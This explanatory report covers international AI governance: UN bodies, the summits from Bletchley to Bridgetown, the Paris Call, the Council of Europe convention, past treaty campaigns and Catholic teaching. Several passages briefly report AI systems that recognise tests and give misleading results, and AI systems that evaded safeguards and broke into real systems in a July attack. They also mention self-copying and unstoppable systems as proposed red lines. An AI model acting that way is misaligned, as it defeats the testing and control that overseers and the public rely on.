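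One of the two co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. What came out of Geneva was a summary that he and his co-chair from El Salvador wrote themselves. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging effects that countries must weigh.
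- Gaps in computing power, skills and data decide which countries benefit.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these, and none commits a government to anything. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. During that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

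### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments were also meeting outside the UN. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. France hosted that summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign its final statement. India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and gave more attention to development and access.

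The Seoul summit probably changed what some companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before it, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. That deadline explains the timing better than a sudden shared interest in safety does. California later made the same kind of promise a legal duty with SB 53.

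The states at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of the science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the latest edition. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the report repeatedly. When the two agree that a risk is serious, a sceptical government could reasonably object that they are not independent because their experts overlap.

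### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation, supported it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

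The companies promised to be able to shut their models down, to allow outside testing "where appropriate", and to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" presumably lets each company decide which models outsiders may test, although Macron announced the agreement as a commitment to independent and public evaluation.

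Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord of September. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. Companies can therefore choose which promises to make, and campaigners have no single text to cite if they want to hold the whole industry to one standard. The United Kingdom, which did not sign the Call, wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China.

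Two weeks after Paris, Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) notes that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the UN that September, compared with three in 2017. Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

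The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. Mottley said they wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She may have meant the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. A Finnish minister, who had an interest in the call's success, said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

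Guterres can ask for negotiations, but a group of states would have to start them, either by proposing a resolution or by using the consultations already due before May 2027. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and when he spoke in Bridgetown the UN had not yet chosen a successor. His wording does not specify whether the framework should be binding. The General Assembly could adopt a set of principles by majority vote within a year, over American objections, but the United States would be free to ignore the principles.

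### Objections to multilateral governance, and the replies

The most basic limit on multilateral bodies is that they need governments' consent, and the governments with the most AI development to restrain can refuse. Those that sign often have little to restrain. None of the six countries behind the Paris Call, for example, is home to a company that builds the most capable models. But some useful work needs only a majority vote. The United States voted against the scientific panel but could not prevent it from publishing, so every government now has access to an assessment that no AI company wrote. A health ministry in a small country can use it to question a vendor's claims.

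Even among willing states, the search for consensus weakens texts. Natorski observes that multilateral texts on AI typically set its opportunities beside its risks. The Geneva summary follows this pattern, giving each a sentence but no guidance on which should prevail when they conflict. Shared definitions are a more useful product of consensus, and states can agree on them without agreeing on what to ban. If one country counts only deaths as serious AI incidents and another counts every escaped agent, nobody can tell from their reports whether the problem is growing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York and California have already had to coordinate their definitions of an AI incident.

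The UN is also slow. Leaders agreed to create the panel in September 2024 and received its first report 21 months later. In the report, the panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that rate held throughout, the tasks grew 8 to 38 times longer over those 21 months. But most of the delay came from negotiation. Once the Assembly had appointed the scientists, they reported in less than five months, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment. The thematic briefs could be faster still, though the panel shouldn't sacrifice the outside review that makes the climate reports credible.

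Verification is harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency can count nuclear material, but inspectors cannot tell what a model will do by examining its chips. Tests are also unreliable because leading systems are increasingly able to recognise a test and produce misleading results, according to the United Nations report. The industry's concentration helps somewhat, since two countries host 90% of the largest supercomputers' capacity and inspectors would have relatively few sites to monitor for very large training runs. Guterres told the Security Council the day after Bridgetown that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Scientists could develop those methods before any treaty exists. But inspectors would still need American and Chinese permission to access the sites,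 and companies can improve a model without another large training run.

The UN has no authority over companies, which are subject to the laws of the countries where they operate. Multilateral bodies have tried to compensate by involving companies directly. In June 2026 France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to the G7 summit. The next month, the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission whose members include Nvidia's Jensen Huang, other executives and heads of state. Companies that take part can make promises directly, as they did in Seoul, but they can also steer the discussion towards subjects that suit them. The commission's first priority was internet access for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthy aim that doesn't require any AI developer to slow down. International standards have more effect on companies when governments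 write them into national law.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes all of this harder. Their positions have diverged since Bletchley:

| Text or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed |
| UN panel appointments, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
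| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | Leads | Outside |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Outside | Leads |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Pax Silica is an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's proposed alternative, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which policy experts said China's organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. Several also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer. They did not expect the UN to achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to an incident involving a freely downloadable model.

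The United States and China can still agree on general texts. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI and a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. But neither these resolutions nor the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 limits what anyone builds, so the two seem unlikely to agree on such limits at present.

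The best remaining argument for the UN is that the General Assembly gives every country a vote, including the majority that have no frontier AI company. People in these countries use the models, and their hospitals and banks are exposed when an AI agent attacks outside systems. Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation offer them only a place in projects led by others. But their governments may not use their votes for safety. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Giving poorer countries more say is fairer whatever they ask for, but it could well create more pressure to spread AI quickly than to restrain it.

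Multilateral work may therefore matter most as preparation. If a serious incident made the US and Chinese governments want an agreement, they could negotiate faster with definitions, test methods and a trusted group of scientists already in place. But this benefit depends on such an incident, which might come too late.

### What a binding treaty adds

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, wrote a binding treaty on AI called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. China did not take part in the negotiations.

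A state that ratifies the Council of Europe's convention on AI must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has to assess risks, give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights, set up an oversight mechanism, and report regularly to the other parties. It must also consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses. Unlike a summit promise, which a minister can drop without telling anyone, these duties continue after an election unless the new government formally withdraws.

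The convention is much weaker on frontier AI. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state may choose between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and test it internally with little restriction from the convention. The convention has no inspectors and no fines, so a developer has much more to fear from the European Union's AI Act.

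A signature alone also does not oblige a country to carry out a treaty's main provisions. The US government signed the convention under Joe Biden, but a president normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The convention needed only five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, so willing states can go ahead without the reluctant ones, which remain unbound.

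So legal force stops governments from abandoning their promises so easily, but it leaves the other problems largely in place. The loose rules for private companies were one of the concessions negotiators made in trying to keep the United States and other non-European countries involved. A treaty that restrained frontier developers would have to be stricter on the points where these governments wanted flexibility. Campaigners for weapons treaties have sometimes dealt with this problem by getting willing states to adopt strong treaties without the major military powers.

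### What civil society may do in these forums

Non-governmental organisations can attend many UN meetings, submit written statements and sometimes speak. They cannot vote, and they usually have to leave when governments negotiate a text. The Global Dialogue is more open than most UN processes. Its co-chairs invited stakeholders as well as states to apply to lead thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. More than 1,000 organisations took part in Geneva, and the consultations beforehand received over 1,500 written submissions. Civil society groups from many countries discussed the meeting with the co-chairs immediately afterwards, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

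Many participants still found it hard to be heard. In CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, five coalitions ask for civil society speakers from developing countries in the plenary, at least two weeks' notice for speakers, help with visas, and a way for people who don't get to speak to contribute. Visas could matter more at the next session, which is in New York in 2027. A 1947 agreement obliges the United States to let people with UN business reach the headquarters, but American officials still process the visa applications, and their government opposes the Dialogue.

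The Geneva summary suggests that non-government groups gained little influence over its wording by attending. Most of them had put safety first, but none of the summary's four areas of convergence is about keeping powerful models under control. Two of the areas include capacity, which was the governments' first choice. Child protection features prominently, but governments supported that too, so it is weak evidence of civil society's influence.

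Civil society groups can also lose access as a text becomes more serious. They attended the Council of Europe's negotiations as observers, but in early 2023 the negotiators, at the request of the United States, moved the drafting to a group that only potential signatories could join. The Holy See took part in the negotiations as a state.

The Dialogue's new co-chairs must take account of "contributions from other stakeholders" as they prepare the common understandings before May 2027. A church or campaign group can send them proposed wording, but will probably need a friendly delegation to defend it once governments start negotiating.

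## How earlier campaigns won treaties, and whether AI is similar

Campaigners with no vote and little money have sometimes persuaded governments to ban a weapon or write off billions of dollars in debt. Supporters of limits on frontier AI often cite these successes as precedents. The campaigns on landmines, poor countries' debts, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons are similar enough to compare with efforts to limit AI, but only those on landmines and debt clearly changed what governments did.

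### How norms spread

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is law. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the spread of a norm among states into three stages. At first, advocates try to persuade governments that something most people accept is wrong. If enough governments agree, others copy them because their leaders want to look respectable, often without much pressure from their own citizens. Eventually the norm becomes a habit, as with women's right to vote, which few governments debate today.

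States first adopt a norm because they are persuaded to, but after a tipping point they start copying other states. This rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage fits this pattern. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but it took until 1930 for 20 states, about a third of those that then existed, to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years.

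A norm's success also depends on which states adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so a landmine ban needs countries that make or lay mines. Norms also seem to spread best when they are clear and protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when the harm follows quickly from its cause. This might explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign organised by many of the same people did not.

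This account is more useful for describing past successes than for predicting new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves said that scholars had no theory of why norms reach a tipping point and could not predict when one would.

### The landmine ban

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Religious groups helped survivors speak for themselves. In Cambodia, the Jesuit Refugee Service worked with Tun Channareth, a former soldier who had lost both legs to a mine. He received the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). The Holy See signed the Mine Ban Treaty that December.

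Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed only on restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Austria drafted a text and Norway hosted the negotiations, which campaigners attended as observers. The negotiating rules allowed decisions by vote, so no military power had a veto.

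By May 1997, about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's total, supported a ban on landmines. France and Britain, which both produced mines, began supporting it in mid-1997, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

The treaty changed what its members did as well as the law. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. Casualties have since risen, mainly because of new wars. Civilians made up 90% of casualties in 2024, according to UN News (2025).

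Some members have now left the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, with each withdrawal taking effect six months later. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited the threat from Russia.

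Ukraine could not leave in the same way because the treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect during a war. It has tried to "suspend" the treaty instead, which the campaign's research arm considers unlawful (Landmine Monitor, 2025). Al-Monitor (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had laid new mines. Before the withdrawals, the treaty had 166 members, and 31 countries had never joined. Two of those 31, Russia and Myanmar, have used mines extensively.

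### Jubilee 2000

The campaign to cancel poor countries' debts sought a decision by creditors, so it needed no treaty. Martin Dent, a British politics lecturer, and Bill Peters, a retired diplomat, took the idea from the Book of Leviticus, which tells the Israelites to free slaves and return land every fiftieth year. British aid agencies, many of them Christian, launched Jubilee 2000 in 1996. In a 1994 letter, Pope John Paul II had already proposed making the year 2000 an occasion for reducing debts.

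Churches supplied the campaign with members in places where a London pressure group had none. In May 1998 about 70,000 people formed a human chain in Birmingham, England, where leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, were meeting. The campaign's petition eventually gathered about 24 million signatures. In Cologne in June 1999, the G8 leaders promised deeper debt relief, with a headline total of up to $100 billion.

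A change of government in Germany partly explains the outcome. Helmut Kohl's government had resisted deeper debt relief, but his successor, Gerhard Schröder, proposed it soon after taking office. Britain's finance minister, Gordon Brown, was also pressing for it.

The churches' influence is easier to trace in the United States, where Congress had to approve the money. Members of a church in Alabama visited their congressman, Spencer Bachus, a conservative Republican with no record of interest in African debt. He became one of the bill's main supporters and gave religious reasons for his support. Congress approved $435 million in 2000.

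The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and other creditors have since cancelled more than $100 billion owed by 37 countries. Some of the savings reached ordinary people. Tanzania, for example, abolished primary school fees in 2001 with the help of debt relief. But the campaign got creditors to cancel old loans without changing the rules for new ones, and several of these countries later borrowed heavily again, often from China or private investors.

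### The nuclear ban treaty

Doctors in Melbourne started the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons in 2007. They wanted diplomats to discuss what nuclear weapons do to human bodies instead of deterrence. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on that subject in 2013 and 2014. Norway's next government lost interest and never joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which shows that a campaign can lose a government's support after an election.

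The remaining sponsors, including Austria, Mexico, Ireland and South Africa, took the question to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The World Council of Churches and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement, had campaigned for the treaty for years. The Holy See signed and ratified it on the day it opened for signature.

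The treaty came into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 members, over a third of all states. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. No government is known to have dismantled a warhead because of the treaty, and several are enlarging their arsenals. Some investors did respond. In 2018 the Dutch civil servants' pension fund ABP said it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, although the Netherlands had voted against the treaty.

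The nuclear ban shows the limits of judging a treaty by how many states join it. Its membership has passed one-third of states, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### Autonomous weapons

In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. They wanted to ban autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, before armies used them widely. Because they were trying to prevent a harm, they had no victims to cite as evidence.

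Austria has been the most persistent government sponsor. In 2014 two peace organisations with Christian roots, PAX and Pax Christi, published a declaration in which more than 70 religious leaders supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Holy See has also argued for binding rules as a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where talks on these weapons began in 2014.

On 21 November 2026, the 128 members of the CCW, the consensus forum that had failed to ban landmines, ended a review conference without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said the existing laws of war were sufficient. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a treaty. They got a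 mandate for experts to draft a text in 2027 and 2028, but the text's legal status was left open. The Swiss chair of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* may overstate support, because Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting a binding text or being open to negotiating one. Even if only 80 states support a binding text, that is well over a third of all states, and there has still been no cascade among the main military powers.

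The campaign can point to little change in conduct so far. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it adopted that rule in November 2012, five months before the campaign launched. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that current wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting", Xinhua reported. He again asked states to negotiate a binding treaty, which he had once hoped they would conclude by 2026.

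### What the successful campaigns had in common

The landmine and debt campaigns had visible victims, something to count, governments willing to sponsor them, and a demand that required little sacrifice from the strongest states. The other campaigns, and any campaign to limit frontier AI, lack at least one of these.

| | Landmines | Poor countries' debt | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
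|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Many, mostly civilians | People without schools or clinics | Survivors of bombings and tests | Few confirmed cases | Few so far; the worst feared harms are in the future |
| Something to count | Mines | Dollars | Warheads | Very little, since software makes the difference | Chips and data centres, but not what a model can do |
| Cost to the strongest states | Low | Low | Very high | High | Very high |
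| Government sponsors | Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa | Britain, Germany | Austria, Mexico, Ireland, South Africa | Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Norway, Finland and others |
| Result on paper | Treaty, 1997 | Creditors' agreements, 1999 and 2005 | Treaty, 2017 | Mandate to draft a text, 2026 | Leaders' statement, 2026 |
| Change in conduct | Large, now partly reversing | Large, but not permanent | Little, mostly among investors | Little | Little so far |

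How much states have to give up looks like the most important of these conditions. The nuclear campaign had victims, countable warheads and committed sponsors, but it still did not win over any state that has the weapons. By contrast, Western armies had limited use for landmines in 1997, and many of the cancelled debts would never have been repaid in full.

Four campaigns are too few to prove this, and someone could pick others. The landmine withdrawals are a better test. The treaty, the weapon and the injuries stayed the same, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it seem riskier to go without mines, and five governments near Russia then left the treaty.

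On this evidence, frontier AI is most like nuclear weapons. The United States and China both see it as a source of economic and military strength and fear falling behind. AI is also harder to inspect than warheads.

Some differences favour the AI campaigners. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas dozens of countries once produced landmines. Some of the people running these companies also say they want to slow down, which mine manufacturers did not say. And the United States and China would have more reason to accept a limit if both governments came to believe that they might lose control of their own systems. A limit that applied to both would then protect each of them, much as arms control did in the Cold War.

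The superpowers drove the main Cold War agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. The convention shows that rivals can agree to ban a whole class of weapon, but it is a poor precedent for campaigners who hope to bypass Washington and Beijing. It also had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining, which shows the risk of signing a treaty without verification.

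### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, helped launch a campaign at the UN General Assembly for a global agreement on AI. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It calls for the agreement to be in operation by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

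More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed. They include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, senior Chinese scientists, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who became co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel, also signed. Their support gives the campaign sympathetic listeners at the UN, but a hostile government could use it to question the panel's neutrality. None of the signatory organisations is a church. The campaign has far more expertise than Jubilee 2000 had, but no comparable network of local members.

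The organisers do not campaign for any particular red line, but they give examples. AI systems would not be allowed to decide to launch nuclear weapons or to copy themselves without human permission, and developers would not be allowed to build a system that people cannot shut down. Leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats probably made it easier to collect signatures. But it also made the campaign's demand less clear than "ban landmines", which ministers knew exactly how to act on. Finnemore and Sikkink associate such clarity with successful norms.

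Some of these red lines could build on existing norms. Finnemore and Sikkink discuss research suggesting that the chemical weapons ban lasted partly because people associated such weapons with poison, which was already taboo. A rule against releasing models that help people make chemical or biological weapons could rely on treaties that most states have joined. The body that oversees the chemical weapons ban began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026. The American and Chinese presidents already agreed in 2024 that humans should stay in control of nuclear launch decisions. That promise was easy to make because neither military wanted to give up the decision, and nobody can verify it.

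The organisers' timetable has slipped. They hoped that the New Delhi summit in February would endorse initial red lines and that the UN's Global Dialogue in July would produce a list, but neither happened. Under the timetable, governments were to start treaty negotiations by December, through either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing states.

In September 2026, leaders headed by Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published a statement that is the closest governments have come to a treaty on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain capability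 thresholds. The statement does not prohibit anything or start negotiations.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission behind the statement on 22 September. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were not among them. Two days later, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) put the number at more than 27 heads of state and government. For comparison, a third of the UN's members would be about 65 countries.

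It is hard to tell whether the red lines campaign caused any of this. Its organisers say they worked with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in six months. The workshops drew representatives of the European Union and seven national governments. Of these eight, the EU, Canada, Denmark and Singapore signed the leaders' statement in its first days, while the UK, Brazil, India and Japan did not. Half is a much higher rate than among governments worldwide, but governments that send officials to workshops on AI risk probably cared about it already.

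The Hugging Face attack in July probably explains the timing of the leaders' text better than the campaign does. The text mentions AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during testing and broken into real-world systems, which fits that attack. Its passage on thresholds and verification resembles what the campaign had been asking for, but other experts had made similar proposals. On the grades of influence, the campaign has won attention and perhaps some wording.

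Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The July attack prompted a statement within about two months, but no negotiation. The campaign's deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not agreed on any red lines. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres asked in November for safeguards within a year, which implies a date in late 2027.

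The organisers have since made their demand more specific. In the AI Safety Connect statement, they and other groups asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, until it can be done safely. They want a common threshold that independent experts verify, because companies currently set and judge their own limits. This demand is easier for a minister to understand than the original one. It would also hurt the leading companies much more, since they are racing to automate their own research.

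### Whether a treaty needs the leading powers

CeSIA and The Future Society argue that the landmine and nuclear bans show what middle powers and civil society can do when the largest military powers refuse to join. The bans do show that they can produce treaties without those powers, but what such treaties achieve is disputed.

Defenders of these treaties say that a ban stigmatises conduct even among states that reject it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the United States would not have needed to explain why it kept landmines in South Korea if there had been no norm against them. It also hardly used mines after 1991, despite never joining the mine ban treaty. When it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, officials stressed that the mines would deactivate themselves after a short time, which suggests that the norm still had some force.

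Critics call these treaties symbolic because the states that join are mostly those with nothing to give up. They also worry that stigma is one-sided, since activists can embarrass a democratic government much more easily than an authoritarian one. Estonia or Finland could fairly say that the landmine treaty restrained them but not Russia. A similar worry about AI is common in Washington. If public disapproval slowed American companies but not Chinese ones, it could give the less open country an advantage without making anyone safer.

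Stigma seems to work best against conduct that outsiders can see and that the violator can do without. Using landmines met both conditions for most Western armies in the 1990s. Training a more capable model meets neither, because companies can do it in private and believe that their survival depends on it. Narrower acts are better targets, such as releasing a model that can copy itself across the internet, which a company would find hard to hide and even harder to defend.

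AI companies may also be easier to embarrass than armies, because they need staff and customers who can go elsewhere. According to CeSIA and The Future Society, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million Pentagon contract. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to keep the same limits. This is some evidence that a norm against autonomous weapons can affect what companies do, but it does not show that a treaty is necessary, because there was no treaty at the time.

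A treaty among willing states could do more than express disapproval if it had economic consequences. Members might agree to bar models that had not passed independent tests, or to stop their governments from buying them. The landmine treaty's members had no similar leverage over Russia, but AI companies want to sell in Germany, Canada and Australia, whose leaders all signed the September statement. An American company would probably submit to testing rather than lose such large markets, as with the EU's AI Act, though models it used only internally might go untested. The US government might also retaliate with tariffs or by limiting access to American chips.

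## How the Catholic Church tries to shape AI policy

Catholic groups helped win the landmine ban and the cancellation of poor countries' debts, mostly by organising members and helping survivors to speak. The Church has begun its work on AI with teaching instead. Two popes have set out what they think governments should do, and bishops, diplomats and Catholic politicians are trying to turn that into policy. The Church counts about 1.4 billion members and has its own diplomatic service, so it can reach more governments than any other religious body. Its teaching has attracted much attention, but there is no good evidence yet that it has caused a law, a treaty or a company's decision.

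### From the G7 to an encyclical

On 14 June 2024, Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He called AI both fascinating and terrifying, said that a machine should never choose to take a human life, and asked the leaders to work towards banning autonomous weapons. Their joint statement did not call for a ban, but encouraged more states to join a non-binding, American-led declaration on responsible military AI.

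In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new"), a doctrinal note on AI and human intelligence. It treats AI as a product of human intelligence, not a rival form of it. The note argues that people think with bodies, in relationships and in search of truth, while a machine performs tasks. A machine therefore cannot bear moral responsibility, which stays with the people who design, sell and use it. The note also warns that a few companies hold much of the power over AI.

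Francis died that April. His successor chose the name Leo partly because he saw a parallel between AI and the Industrial Revolution, which Leo XIII faced in the 1890s, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*. Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers of 15 May 1891, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He released it ten days later at an event where a co-founder of Anthropic appeared. It has five chapters and runs to 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”*.

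Days before the release, Leo approved a Vatican commission on AI, an in-house body with no authority over companies or governments. On 30 October the commission met outside researchers at the Vatican. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, co-sponsored the meeting with the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026).

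Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, gave the researchers five considerations. In the one most relevant to frontier AI, he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control. He criticised those who see AI development only as a race, because they watch the finishing line and forget the people left behind.

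Leo also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personality. If a system harmed someone, he argued, the victim could end up facing a faceless entity while the humans responsible stayed hidden. In paragraph 99 of the encyclical he writes that AI systems have no experiences, no body and no inner knowledge of love or responsibility. Some philosophers consider machine experience an open question. But the point about responsibility doesn't depend on the answer, since a company could use a machine's legal personality to avoid blame whether or not the machine was conscious.

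### The encyclical's argument about power

Paragraph 95 concerns private control of infrastructure. A company that owns systems people depend on can make choices for millions who did not elect it and cannot remove it. Leo XIV (2026) cited this paragraph in August in *Ai Partecipanti al Meeting dell'International Catholic Legislators Network*, when he warned Catholic politicians about a subtle form of domination in which algorithms determine whom the public sees and unaccountable platforms influence debate. Anthropic exercised this kind of power when it chose which organisations could use its Mythos model first, although it had a safety reason for limiting access.

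Leo does not think this concentration of power is inevitable. He holds that AI's future depends on human choices, and that people have a duty to guide, change and sometimes refuse its applications (paragraphs 97 and 104). He therefore asks for adequate legal frameworks, independent oversight, education for users and a politics that does not abdicate its task (paragraphs 105–106). The White House accord of September, under which companies choose their own auditors, mostly falls short of this standard.

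Paragraph 107 bears most directly on AI safety. Researchers call an AI system aligned when it reliably acts on the values its designers intended. Leo objects that somebody still has to choose those values. If a few people define morality for systems that everyone uses, better alignment would increase their power, because the systems would carry out their preferences more reliably. He therefore wants people to debate openly the ethical code that AI systems follow and to judge it by shared standards of social justice. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but the companies write these documents themselves and can change them.

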